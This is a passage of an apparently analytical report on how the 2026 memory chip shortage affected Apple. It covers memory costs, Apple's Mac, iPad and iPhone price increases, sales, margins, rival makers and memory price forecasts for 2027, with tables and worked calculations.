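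Apple's own contracts may have delayed the increase further. In January Morgan Stanley believed Apple had secured enough flash to last through the March quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Apple reportedly locks in NAND through 2026 ahead of DRAM price spike*, though it faced steep price increases for DRAM. Kuo reported that Apple's DRAM prices now changed every three months instead of every six, as Wccftech's *Apple’s Cost Management Efforts Pay Off* recounts. The shorter interval cuts the longest possible delay before a market increase reaches Apple from six months to three.

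Apple may also pay less than analysts think. Newsquawk's *Apple's (AAPL) iPhone 18 Pro 256 GB BOM cost*, a market commentary, argues that outside estimates have often overstated the pressure on Apple because its size, long-term agreements and prepayments get it better prices, though Apple had lost some of that bargaining power by 2026.

Forecasts of Apple's costs for all of 2026 came much closer to the actual change in margin. Citi expected memory to take 1.4 points off Apple's gross margin in 2026. *Apple Stock To Rise Despite Memory Chip Crunch* (Sen, 2026) puts Bernstein's estimate at 1.5 points by the end of the year. iTiger's *Here's How Apple's Stock Can Surge* reports that Bernstein based its estimate on much smaller price increases, 237% for phone DRAM and 70% for flash since the second quarter of 2025.

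JPMorgan's estimate gives a similar result. An extra $49 of memory in each of 240 million iPhones would cost $11.8 billion a year. Savings on other parts would offset nearly half of that cost, leaving a net increase of $26 per phone, or $6.2 billion, which is 1.3% of Apple's fiscal 2026 sales. This calculation is crude because it applies a Pro model's costs to every iPhone.

The yearly estimate depends most on the price of DRAM. In the low case, raising it from $10 to $15 per gigabyte adds $16 billion to the yearly bill. Raising the average iPhone's flash from 256 to 384 gigabytes adds $6 billion, and raising the flash price from $0.20 to $0.25 per gigabyte adds $4 billion. The number of devices matters much less. Ten million more iPhones would add $1.5 billion, and ten million more iPads about $1 billion, so errors in the weakly supported iPad and Mac volumes are unlikely to change the estimate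 much. The commitments also depend on the ordering period, because each extra week of memory orders at late-2026 prices adds $0.9 billion in the low case and $1.7 billion in the high case.

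## Apple's price increases and how buyers and rivals responded

Tim Cook told The Wall Street Journal on 17 June 2026, "Unfortunately, price increases are unavoidable," as quoted in MacRumors' *Here's How Much the iPhone 18 Pro Could Cost* (2026). He said Apple had tried to shield its customers, but the situation had become "unsustainable". Eight days later Apple raised the price of every Mac and iPad, and in September it raised iPhone prices too.

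### Macs and iPads in June

Apple blamed its price increases on AI data centers' demand for memory and storage. "We have never seen a component price increase this ..." it said in a statement. MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (2026) lists the new US starting prices.

| Product | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
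| MacBook Air | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iMac | $1,299 | $1,499 | 15% |
| Mac mini (M4) | $599 | $799 | 33% |
| Mac mini (M4 Pro) | $1,399 | $1,599 | 14% |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |
| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% |
| iPad mini | $499 | $599 | 20% |
| iPad Air | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |

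Apple also raised the prices of the Apple TV, HomePod speakers and Vision Pro headset. The Apple TV with Ethernet rose from $149 to $249, the largest percentage increase of all. Pixel Envy's *Apple’s Price Increases Have Arrived* calculates an average increase of $269, but this average counts the $1,300 rise on one Mac Studio the same as the $100 rise on the basic iPad, which far more people buy. The median increase in MacRumors' list is $200.

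Most devices kept the same memory and storage. The M4 Mac mini is a complicated case because Apple had stopped selling the 256-gigabyte version, then brought it back in June at $799. According to EveryMac's *June 2026 Apple Price Hikes* (2026), the next model up rose from $799 to $999, so a $799 Mac mini now came with half as much storage as before.

EveryMac also notes that Apple dropped some high-end configurations. Of those that remained, models with more memory or storage often had larger price increases. The iPad Air with the most storage went up by $250, while the other versions went up by $150. One Mac Studio went from $2,499 to $3,499.

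Apple had already raised the MacBook Air's starting price in March, when it launched a new version at $1,099 with 512 gigabytes of storage, as Asianet Newsable's *Apple Increases Prices Of Its New MacBook Air And Pro Models* (2026) reports. The previous version started at $999 with 256 gigabytes. At the end of June, the cheapest MacBook Air cost $300 more than at the start of March, but it had twice the storage.

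### iPhones in September

On 9 September Apple introduced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max at higher prices than the models they replaced, and raised the prices of the older iPhones it still sold. The table combines US prices from Dhaka Tribune and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026). The old prices for the Pro models are those of the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max.

| Model | 256 GB | 512 GB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
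|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,099 to $1,199 | $1,299 to $1,399 | $1,499 to $1,799 | $2,399 (new option) |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,199 to $1,299 | $1,399 to $1,499 | $1,599 to $1,899 | $1,999 to $2,499 |
| iPhone Air | $999 to $1,099 | $1,199 to $1,299 | $1,399 to $1,699 | |
| iPhone 17 | $799 to $899 | $999 to $1,099 | | |
| iPhone 17e | $599 to $699 | $799 to $899 | | |

The 128-gigabyte iPhone 16 went from $699 to $799. None of the older phones had any hardware changes, according to iClarified's *Apple Raises Prices on All Older iPhones Still on Sale by $100* (2026). Some increases were larger abroad. The iPhone 17 rose by €150, based on prices in Thurrott's *Apple Just Raised the Price of All Current iPhone Models*.

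In earlier years Apple cut the price of the previous base iPhone by $100 each September, as BGR's *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo* (2026) points out. A similar cut would have lowered the iPhone 17 to $699, so a buyer who had waited for it paid $200 more than expected. But the cut normally comes when a new base model arrives, and Apple had postponed the base iPhone 18 to spring 2027.

Analysts had expected larger increases. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Price Hike to Be Lower Than Expected* (2026) lists forecast increases for the Pro models of up to $200 from IDC, $150 to $200 from TrendForce and as much as $300 from Jeff Pu of GF Securities. IDC's *iPhone Event* (2026) called the pricing Apple's most surprising announcement. The folding iPhone Duo started at $1,999, $500 less than the industry expected. Apple also kept the starting prices of its watches the same and cut the price of its cheapest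 AirPods with noise cancellation from $179 to $129. Watches and earphones contain little memory, so holding their prices down cost Apple less.

### Whether the increases cover the memory

The iPhone 18 Pro with 256 gigabytes of storage costs $100 more than its predecessor, but its memory could cost Apple $144 more, according to TechInsights estimates reported by PhoneArena (2026). The table applies the same prices per gigabyte to other devices, assuming 12 gigabytes of DRAM in each iPhone, 16 in the MacBook Air and 96 in the Mac Studio.

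| Device | Price increase | Estimated extra memory cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro, 256 GB | $100 | $144 | –$44 |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 512 GB | $100 | $182 | –$82 |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 1 TB | $300 | $258 | +$42 |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max, 2 TB | $500 | $410 | +$90 |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $200 | $217 | –$17 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra), 1 TB | $1,300 | $1,000 | +$300 |

On TechInsights' estimates for autumn, Apple absorbs part of the extra cost in its popular configurations and recovers more than the extra cost in the expensive ones. It can do this because people who need a terabyte of storage in a phone have few alternatives, while the starting price influences far more buyers. But Apple raised Mac prices in June, so the $200 increase on the MacBook Air may have more than covered the extra cost in the first months.

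Even if Apple raised the price by the full added cost of memory, its percentage margin would fall. Suppose the MacBook Air had a gross margin of 40% at $1,099, so it cost Apple $659 and earned $440. An extra $217 of memory would raise the cost to $876. The table shows what Apple would earn at three prices.

| Price | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| $1,299 (the actual price) | $423 | 32.6% |
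| $1,316 (recovers the extra cost) | $440 | 33.4% |
| $1,460 (restores the margin) | $584 | 40.0% |

Even at $1,316, where the profit is the same as before, the profit margin is lower because the price is higher. Restoring the 40% margin would take a price increase of $361.

Based on TechInsights' figures, the iPhone's total cost rises from $582 to $726 and its price from $1,099 to $1,199, so the profit falls from $517 to $473 and the margin from 47.0% to 39.4%. Apple would have to charge $1,243 to keep the same profit and $1,371 to keep the same margin. The second price is close to the $1,399 that PhoneArena suggested in June. These margins are somewhat too high because Apple receives less than the full retail price when a carrier or another retailer sells the phone.

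If the phone's total cost rose by only $26, from $514 to $540, as JPMorgan estimates, a $100 price increase would instead raise Apple's profit per phone from $585 to $659 and its margin from 53.2% to 55.0%. Apple's forecast of a lower margin for the December quarter fits TechInsights' estimate better, although that forecast covers other products besides the iPhone 18 Pro.

The June price increases probably raised Apple's September-quarter margin considerably. If the average price Apple received for Macs and iPads rose by 15% to 20%, roughly in line with list prices, the increases accounted for $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion of the $17.0 billion in sales of those devices. Without that revenue, and with the same number of devices sold, Apple's total margin excluding tariff refunds would have been 45.6% to 45.9% instead of 46.9%. On that assumption, higher prices offset at least one percentage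 point of the margin lost to memory and other costs.

### Sales after the increases

Apple's iPhone revenue rose 17.5% in the September quarter from a year earlier, and Mac revenue rose 23.7%, while iPad revenue fell 10.4%. A price increase raises revenue even if Apple sells the same number of devices. Snell writes that without unit sales from Apple, it is impossible to judge how much of the growth came from higher prices.

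To roughly separate the two, the table divides the change in Apple's sales by research firms' estimates of the change in shipments. The result is how much the average price would have had to rise.

| Product | Apple's sales | Estimated shipments | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | up 17.5% | flat (Omdia) | up 17.5% |
| Mac | up 23.7% | down 11.3% (IDC) | up 39% |
| iPad | down 10.4% | down 27.5% (Omdia) | up 24% |

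The iPad's implied price increase is believable, because its starting prices rose by 20% to 29%, but the Mac's is too high to believe. Most Mac prices rose by less than 20%, and the cheap MacBook Neo, which Apple had not yet launched a year earlier, should have pulled the average down. IDC probably undercounted Macs, at least relative to the previous year. John Ternus also told analysts that Apple had never sold more Macs in a fiscal year, though most of that year came before the price increases.

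The iPhone's implied increase cannot come mainly from the new prices, which applied for less than three of the quarter's 13 weeks. Customers may have bought more of the expensive models, or Omdia's estimate may be low. Retailers also stocked up on iPhones before the expected increase, according to Omdia findings reported in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Apple counts a sale when it ships a phone to a retailer or carrier, so early stocking raises one quarter's sales and lowers the next quarter's. Omdia describes Chinese demand as resilient, but Michael Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the results, that Apple's sales in China fell more than $1 billion short of analysts' estimates.

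Apple was short of Macs and iPads after the June price increases, which makes their sales results even harder to interpret. Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, said in November that both would probably remain in short supply through the holiday quarter. If 100 people would buy a Mac at the old price and 90 at the new one, but Apple can make only 80, it sells 80 at either price, and its sales figures do not show the ten buyers it lost. Strong Mac sales therefore do not prove that buyers accepted the higher prices, and they also had other causes. Mac sales had already risen 29% in the June quarter, when, according to TechSpot, the MacBook Neo sold so well that Apple doubled its production target and people running AI agents at home bought up the Mac mini.

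Cook's warning may also have led some customers to buy earlier. Pixel Envy argues that announcing a price increase shortly beforehand temporarily boosts a company's sales as customers rush to buy at the old price. Both the warning and the June increases came just before the June quarter ended, so any rush would have raised that quarter's sales and reduced the next quarter's. Fortune reported that other retailers were slower to change their prices, which gave customers more time to buy at the old ones.

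iPad shipments are the best hint that higher prices put buyers off. They fell by 8% in the June quarter, less than the whole tablet market's 10%, according to Omdia data in iClarified's *Apple Holds Tablet Lead Despite 8% iPad Shipment Decline in Q2 2026* (2026). In the following quarter, as Apple's prices rose, iPad shipments fell by 27.5%, more than the market's 23%. iTouch.hu's *iPad szállítások 27,5%-os zuhanása Q3-ban* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Omdia figures, puts Apple's loss of market share at 2.2 percentage points from a year earlier.

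Factors other than price may also explain the decline. Himani Mukka, Omdia's research manager, said that supply limits had kept tablet makers from offering the major upgrades consumers were waiting for. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, blamed the comparison with a year earlier, when the basic iPad had sold well. If Apple could not make enough iPads, it could have sold some of the missing units at the new price.

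Early holiday news does not settle the question. On Black Friday, US carriers offered up to $1,200 off the latest iPhones, some with free or discounted watches and iPads, according to AppleInsider's *Black Friday iPhone deals go beyond $1,200 off with free Apple gear* (2026). A customer who qualifies for such a deal may hardly notice a $100 increase in the list price. Apple had also raised production of the iPhone Duo to meet strong demand, but the Duo has no earlier model to compare it with, and it cost less than people had expected. Research firms normally publish their first holiday-quarter estimates in January.

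### Rival phone and computer makers

Apple raised prices later than many of its rivals. Samsung added $100 to the basic Galaxy S26 at the start of 2026, and Xiaomi also charged more, according to PhoneArena. Microsoft, Lenovo, HP and Dell had all raised prices by the end of June. IDC expected computer prices to rise by 15% to 20% in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：Q3全球PC出货量同比下滑20.1%，惠普降30.9%、联想降22.6%* (2026). Apple's later increases on most Macs were in the same range.

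Most rivals lost far more volume than Apple. The table shows Omdia's phone estimates and IDC's computer estimates for the third calendar quarter of 2026. The shares are the firms' own or are calculated from their shipment figures.

| Maker | Shipments | Change from a year earlier | Market share, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (phones) | 57.8 million | down 5% | 19% to 23% |
| Apple (phones) | 56.5 million | flat | 18% to 22% |
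| Xiaomi (phones) | 30.7 million | down 29% | 14% to 12% |
| OPPO (phones) | 23.4 million | down 39% | 12% to 9% |
| vivo (phones) | 19.3 million | down 33% | 9% to 8% |
| Lenovo (computers) | 14.9 million | down 22.6% | 24.5% to 23.8% |
| HP (computers) | 10.3 million | down 30.9% | 19.0% to 16.4% |
| Dell (computers) | 7.6 million | down 25.0% | 12.9% to 12.1% |
| Apple (computers) | 5.9 million | down 11.3% | 8.5% to 9.5% |

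Other firms found the same pattern in phones. Counterpoint estimated that worldwide shipments fell 20% and that only Apple and Samsung gained share (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the largest drop on record and says Chinese brands are particularly exposed because they sell so many cheap phones. These brands have to choose between protecting their margins and keeping their customers.

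According to Omdia, Xiaomi prioritized its margins and repeatedly adjusted prices in different countries. Its shipments fell by 28% in India and 20% in China. Omdia also found that makers of mass-market phones were changing the amounts of memory and storage they offered and selling fewer models. Apple also removed options, but at the top of its range, and it did not cut the memory in its standard models.

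Stockpiling makes computer shipments a less reliable guide to demand. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) explains that manufacturers and retailers bought heavily in the first half of the year to get ahead of price increases, then spent the third quarter selling that stock. Some of the fall in shipments at HP, Dell and Lenovo therefore reflects the earlier buying, though IDC also says that high prices were suppressing demand.

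Apple's lead over the computer market in shipment growth narrowed after it raised prices. In the second quarter, its shipments rose by 10.1% while the market's fell by 3.8%, according to IDC figures reported by 9to5Mac, a gap of about 14 percentage points. In the third quarter, the gap was about 9 points. Higher prices may have contributed to the change, but so may the shortage of Macs or the fading novelty of the MacBook Neo.

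Company-wide margins are a poor basis for comparing Apple with these rivals. Samsung makes memory as well as phones, so higher memory prices help its chip business even as they hurt its phone business. Dell sells AI servers, and Xiaomi sells cars. None of them has a services business that contributes as much to its total margin as Apple's does.

### Does Apple gain from the shortage?

In the DIGITIMES analysis *Apple isn't a victim of memory price surge; it's the biggest winner*, Chen (2026) argues against treating Apple's price increases like those of other companies. The reasoning for calling Apple a winner is that a cost increase can help a strong company if it hurts weaker competitors more.

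Higher memory prices add proportionally more to the cost of a cheap phone than to that of an iPhone. At TechInsights' prices, a $200 phone with 6 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 gigabytes of flash would cost about $72 more to make, equal to 36% of its price. The extra $144 cost of an iPhone 18 Pro is 13% of its predecessor's price. Apple can raise its price by 9% and accept a smaller profit on each phone, whereas the maker of the cheap phone can raise its price steeply, remove memory or stop selling the phone.

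Apple also has advantages in buying memory. MacTech (2026) reported in March that, according to TrendForce, Apple sells few models with standardized amounts of memory, so it can place large orders for each type of chip and negotiate better long-term contracts. Cult of Mac argues that Apple gets supply deals smaller computer makers cannot match because it combines its purchases for iPhones, iPads and Macs. These advantages have weakened as Apple has lost leverage over the memory makers, but it still has more leverage than a small phone brand.

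A lower margin on the iPhone could be a good investment for Apple if it wins customers from rivals. Someone who switches from a Xiaomi phone may pay for years for iCloud storage and apps, which are far more profitable than devices. Apple charged at least $50 less for the iPhone 18 Pro than IDC had expected. On 30 million phones, that would come to at least $1.5 billion, which Apple might be willing to give up to gain customers while its rivals are weak.

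The shipment data support only part of this argument. By Omdia's count, Apple sold no more iPhones than a year earlier, and its share of the phone market rose by more than four points because other companies sold fewer phones. Many of their customers kept their old phones or bought refurbished ones, and Omdia found that some people in poorer countries went back to phones without apps. A person who can no longer afford a $200 Android phone is unlikely to buy a $699 iPhone. In computers, IDC's figures show that Apple gained share while shipping fewer Macs. In tablets, Apple lost share, while Lenovo, supposedly a weaker rival, increased its shipments by 11.9%.

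Apple's profits are better evidence in its favor. Excluding tariff refunds, gross profit rose by about 11% over the year, from $48.3 billion to $53.7 billion. But the iPhone 17 had sold well since its launch, before memory costs had much effect on Apple, and the MacBook Neo opened a new part of the market. Apple might have made more money with the same products and cheap memory.

To offset the fall in Apple's product margin, the shortage would have had to add about $6.2 billion to Apple's product sales in the September quarter, or two-thirds of their growth over the year. The margin, excluding refunds, fell from 38.7% in the March quarter to about 35.8% in the September quarter, when Apple sold $82.9 billion of products. At the old margin, Apple could have earned the same gross profit on $76.7 billion. Price increases on Macs and iPads account for perhaps $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion of the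 difference. The rest would have had to come from customers Apple would not otherwise have had, and flat iPhone shipments make it doubtful that there were enough of them.

The result depends on the starting point. If that is September 2025, when the product margin was 36.2%, the shortage would have needed to add only $0.9 billion, but import duties were holding that margin down. Neither calculation includes services that new customers might buy in later years.

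Apple has probably gained ground on most other device makers but earned less than it would have if memory were cheap. Samsung better fits the description "biggest winner", even among device makers. It also gained phone share in the third quarter, and it took in $72.8 billion from DRAM.

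## Forecasts for the holiday quarter and 2027

Apple expects sales in the December quarter to rise 7% to 10% from a year earlier, which would make it the company's largest quarter ever. It also expects gross margin to fall to 45% to 46%. Snell's *This is Tim* (2026), a transcript of the January earnings call, gives sales of $143.8 billion for the previous December quarter. The table applies the forecast to that figure.

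| | December 2025 | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $143.8 billion | $153.9 billion | $156.0 billion | $158.2 billion |
| Gross margin | 48.2% | 45% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Cost of sales | $74.5 billion | $84.6 billion | $85.0 billion | $85.4 billion |
| Gross profit | $69.3 billion | $69.2 billion | $71.0 billion | $72.8 billion |

At the midpoint of the forecast range, Apple's sales would be $12.2 billion higher than a year earlier, but its gross profit would rise by only $1.7 billion, and at the low end gross profit would not rise at all.

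Without tariff refunds, the September margin was about 46.9%. A fall to 45.5% in the holiday quarter would amount to roughly $2.2 billion on that quarter's sales. This fall is a poor measure of memory costs because Apple always sells proportionally more devices and fewer services at the end of the year.

Apple forecasts services growth of 8% to 9%, so services would make up about 21% of sales, down from 27.6% in the September quarter. If products and services each kept their September margins, this shift would lower the overall margin to 44.2%. Apple's forecast is higher. If services still earn 76%, an overall margin of 45.5% implies a product margin of about 37.4%, up from 35.8%. Some improvement is normal in the holiday quarter because Apple spreads fixed costs over more devices, and the higher iPhone prices will apply for the whole quarter.

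Comparing the forecast with the previous holiday quarter avoids most of the seasonal problem. The product margin was 40.7% in that quarter, so the forecast implies a drop of 3.3 points, worth about $4.1 billion. Higher retail prices offset some of the increase in memory costs, so the true increase is probably larger than $4.1 billion.

Siri AI's cloud costs and deferred revenue, however, account for some of the drop in gross margin. For example, if Apple deferred $10 from each of 80 million iPhones, it would report $0.8 billion less revenue and gross profit, and its margin would be 0.3 percentage points lower. Apple would record that revenue in later quarters, but it does not recover the higher cost of memory.

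### After the holidays

John Ternus expects the price Apple pays for memory to keep rising after the December quarter, while the benefit of older, cheaper chips fades. The total margin might still rise in the March quarter, when services again make up a larger share of sales. If services made up 28% of sales and had a 76% margin, the product margin could fall from 37.4% to 34% and the total margin would still rise slightly, to 45.8%.

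Investors reacted more to the forecast than to the results. Apple's shares were flat after the results and fell by as much as 4% after the outlook, according to Michael Parekh. MacDailyNews' *Despite posting record earnings, Apple stock swoons* (2026) reports that they were near $325 before the market opened the next day, down from $338.32, a loss of more than $170 billion in market value. Apple's forecast for its December-quarter margin was 1.5 points below the roughly 47% analysts had expected. That difference is worth $2.3 billion, a tiny fraction of the lost value, so investors either expected the squeeze to last or were worried about something else as well. Apple's services forecast was also below the 10.7% growth analysts had expected.

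Earnings estimates roughly indicate the margin analysts expected for all of fiscal 2027. *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings* (Wheatley, 2026) puts expected earnings growth at only 1% "this year". That must mean fiscal 2027, because *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) reports that earnings per share rose 20% to $8.98 in fiscal 2026.

Growth of 1% would bring earnings to about $9.07 a share. To earn that much, Apple would need roughly $239 billion of gross profit if it keeps buying back shares at the same pace, has operating expenses of about $20.6 billion a quarter (the midpoint of its December forecast) and pays 16.5% tax. Its gross margin would then be 46.1% if sales grew 8.5%, or 47.6% if they grew 5%. In fiscal 2026 it was 48.8%, or about 48.1% without refunds. Wheatley published the estimate on the day of the results, so it may not include analysts'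 reactions to the new forecast.

### Where memory prices may go

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through most of 2027, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the forecasts the firm presented in Seoul on 18 November. The last column shows these forecasts compounded.

| Calendar quarter | Forecast change in DRAM price | Price if third quarter of 2026 = 100 |
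|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2026 | up 10–15% | 110–115 |
| First, 2027 | up 5–10% | 116–127 |
| Second, 2027 | up 3–8% | 119–137 |
| Third, 2027 | up 0–5% | 119–143 |
| Fourth, 2027 | up 0–5% | 119–151 |

Counterpoint is slightly more optimistic, expecting smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices around the middle of the year.

Slower memory price increases will not lower Apple's costs, because prices were fairly low early in fiscal 2026. Even if market prices had stopped rising in the third calendar quarter of 2026, their average over Apple's fiscal 2027 would be about 49% higher than over fiscal 2026. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts, the average would be 83% higher.

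A week after the Seoul event, TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027. It now expects DRAM revenue of $1.153 trillion, up 69%, and flash revenue of $419.3 billion, up 29%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory and storage. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) explains that the cuts came from Chinese cloud companies, and that North American ones took up much of the unwanted DRAM but not enough of the flash.

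Flash makers could produce 25–30% more capacity in 2027. TrendForce therefore expects flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, then decline across the market from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) puts the start of a general decline in DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2028. According to GeekRadar, a sharper slowdown in server purchases could bring this forward to the last quarter of 2027, which would still be after Apple's fiscal year ends in September.

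Cheaper flash would help Apple only a little. In the lower of the two estimates of Apple's yearly memory bill, flash costs $16 billion and DRAM $32 billion at late-2026 prices. A 5% fall in flash prices would save $0.8 billion a year, and a 2.5% rise in DRAM prices would cancel that saving.

In August there was already reason to doubt the strongest forecasts. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies' capital spending would grow by another 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. They are unlikely to buy so much memory while spending less on the processors and buildings they need to use it. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through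 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) cites TrendForce's finding that buyers were already economizing by moving some servers from 96- and 128-gigabyte memory modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones.

Micron is much more confident that the shortage will last. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He sees no date for supply and demand to return to balance, which earlier industry forecasts had put in 2028. Micron has committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and is mostly discussing 2028 with customers.

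Those commitments are evidence of demand, but Micron also benefits when customers fear running out. It is asking them to sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they must pay for an agreed amount of memory even if they no longer want it. In June, Micron said it had signed 16 such agreements, most running from 2026 to 2030, with customers including makers of consumer products. Customers would have little reason to sign if they expected memory to be plentiful and cheap in 2028.

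Long contracts can also make a shortage worse for buyers without them. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expects this to happen in 2027. The report is based partly on comments from Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys chips and sells memory modules. Team Group competes with large customers for chips, so it sees the shortage at its worst, and it can charge more for its products when buyers expect higher prices.

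Deutsche Bank expects DRAM supply to stay tight beyond 2028, and Blake mentions warnings of a shortage lasting toward 2030. Lenovo, the largest computer maker, says high memory prices could be normal beyond 2030, according to Liang (2026), in *Lenovo warns elevated memory prices could become the new norm beyond 2030*. Lenovo buys memory, so it gains nothing from high chip prices, but the warning helps it justify its own price increases. HP gave investors a milder outlook in August, saying it expected its costs to rise more slowly in its fiscal 2027, according to Alspach (2026), in *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*.

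Forecasts for 2030 deserve little weight. Memory prices have repeatedly collapsed after makers all expanded at once, and nobody can know in 2026 what demand for AI servers will be four years later.

### Why new factories take so long

A new memory factory typically takes two to three years to build and bring into use. Much of the first two years goes into the building and its clean room, a huge hall with filtered air and very little vibration. The company then installs hundreds of machines, makes test wafers and adjusts the process until enough of the chips work. Each round of adjustments is slow because a wafer spends several months in production. Large customers also test the chips before accepting them.

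Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, said a shortage of clean-room space was holding back chipmakers' spending in early 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Lam had no obvious reason to invent this limit, since it would have liked to sell more machines.

The table lists the main projects, with the dates the companies had announced by early 2026.

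| Company and site | Chips | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea (M15X) | DRAM, mainly for HBM | Production in 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | First clean room opens in February 2027 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho (first factory) | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Significant output from the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea (P5) | DRAM, including HBM | 2028 |
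| Micron, Singapore | Flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho (second factory) | DRAM | End of 2028 |
| Micron, New York State | DRAM | About 2030 |

The Tongluo plant is quicker because Micron agreed to buy an existing factory, with its clean room, from another chipmaker.

Three of these projects should start during 2027, but they will add little supply that year. Mehrotra said that a new factory's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after its first chips. A factory that produces its first wafers in mid-2027 would therefore add meaningful supply in 2028, about when TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall. Chinese makers could also add supply, and EconoTimes reports that most of their planned new capacity should be available within two years.

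New factories may not increase the supply of phone memory, because makers can use the space for HBM and server DRAM if AI companies offer better prices or longer contracts. Apple would still benefit indirectly, because makers would have less reason to convert existing LPDDR lines.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Counterpoint, early 2026: DRAM prices up by as much as 40% through the second quarter | Conventional DRAM prices roughly tripled in two quarters |
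| Morgan Stanley, early 2026: Apple to pay over 50% more for DRAM in the first quarter than in the previous one | Market price of LPDDR5X up about 90%; Apple's price unknown |
| The Wall Street Journal: an iPhone Pro for $1,299 | iPhone 18 Pro at $1,199 |
| Apple, July: September-quarter margin of 47–48% | 47.9% |
| Apple, July: September-quarter sales up 9–11% | Up 12% |

DIGITIMES reported the Counterpoint and Morgan Stanley forecasts, and *Apple postQ* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives Apple's. Analysts underestimated how far memory prices would rise but overestimated how much Apple would charge for a phone. Apple accepted a lower margin, so even a correct forecast of memory prices is a poor guide to its retail prices.

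The earlier underestimates do not mean that the current forecasts are too low. Forecasters were slow to recognize the new shortage in late 2025 and early 2026, and they could be just as slow to recognize its end.

Apple's own forecasts have been more accurate, as expected given that it has already bought many of the parts it will use in the next quarter. If the December quarter follows the pattern of the previous three, the margin will be 45.5% or a little higher. Apple knows less about later quarters, and Ternus gave only a direction for them.

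According to Shrivastava's figures, Apple's June-quarter margin was 2.09 points above analysts' average estimate, but tariff refunds had added almost exactly that much. Without the refunds, the margin would have been about what analysts expected.

### Two cases for fiscal 2027

Both cases below start from the midpoint of Apple's December-quarter forecast. They assume sales in the remaining nine months of fiscal 2027 grow by 6.5%, to $357 billion, and the margin stays at 45.5% if memory prices don't change. They also use the lower estimate of Apple's memory bill, because its reported margins suggest it pays less than market averages. At late-2026 prices, nine months of memory would cost $36 billion, including $24 billion for DRAM.

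In the first case, DRAM prices follow the top of TrendForce's forecast ranges and flash prices stay the same. Apple would pay an average of 18% more for DRAM over the nine months than in the December quarter. In the second case, an abrupt fall in AI spending lowers all memory prices by 30% in January 2027. TrendForce doesn't expect such a fall in DRAM prices, but this case shows what Apple's commitments could cost. The table gives Apple's results if either its contracts follow the market price or half of its purchases have prices fixed at late-2026 levels.

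| Case | Contracts | Change in memory cost | Margin for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices keep rising | All at market prices | up $4.3 billion | 44.7% |
| Prices keep rising | Half at fixed prices | up $2.2 billion | 45.1% |
| Prices fall | All at market prices | down $10.8 billion | 47.6% |
| Prices fall | Half at fixed prices | down $5.4 billion | 46.6% |

Fixed prices would save Apple $2.2 billion in the first case and cost it $5.4 billion in the second. They could still be a good choice, depending on how likely each case is. In late 2026, most forecasters considered rising prices much more likely.

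Apple could cover the $4.3 billion in the first case by raising the average price of its devices by about 1.7%, provided it lost no customers. The regular iPhone 18 and a new iPhone Air, due in the first half of 2027, would be natural candidates for a price increase. If memory prices fell, Apple could keep its higher retail prices and rebuild its margin, unless rivals used cheaper memory to undercut it.

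The calculation leaves out Siri AI and the fading benefit of older chips, both of which could lower the margins. It also leaves out the larger share of services in the remaining quarters, which could raise them. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the margins themselves.

### When commitments become losses

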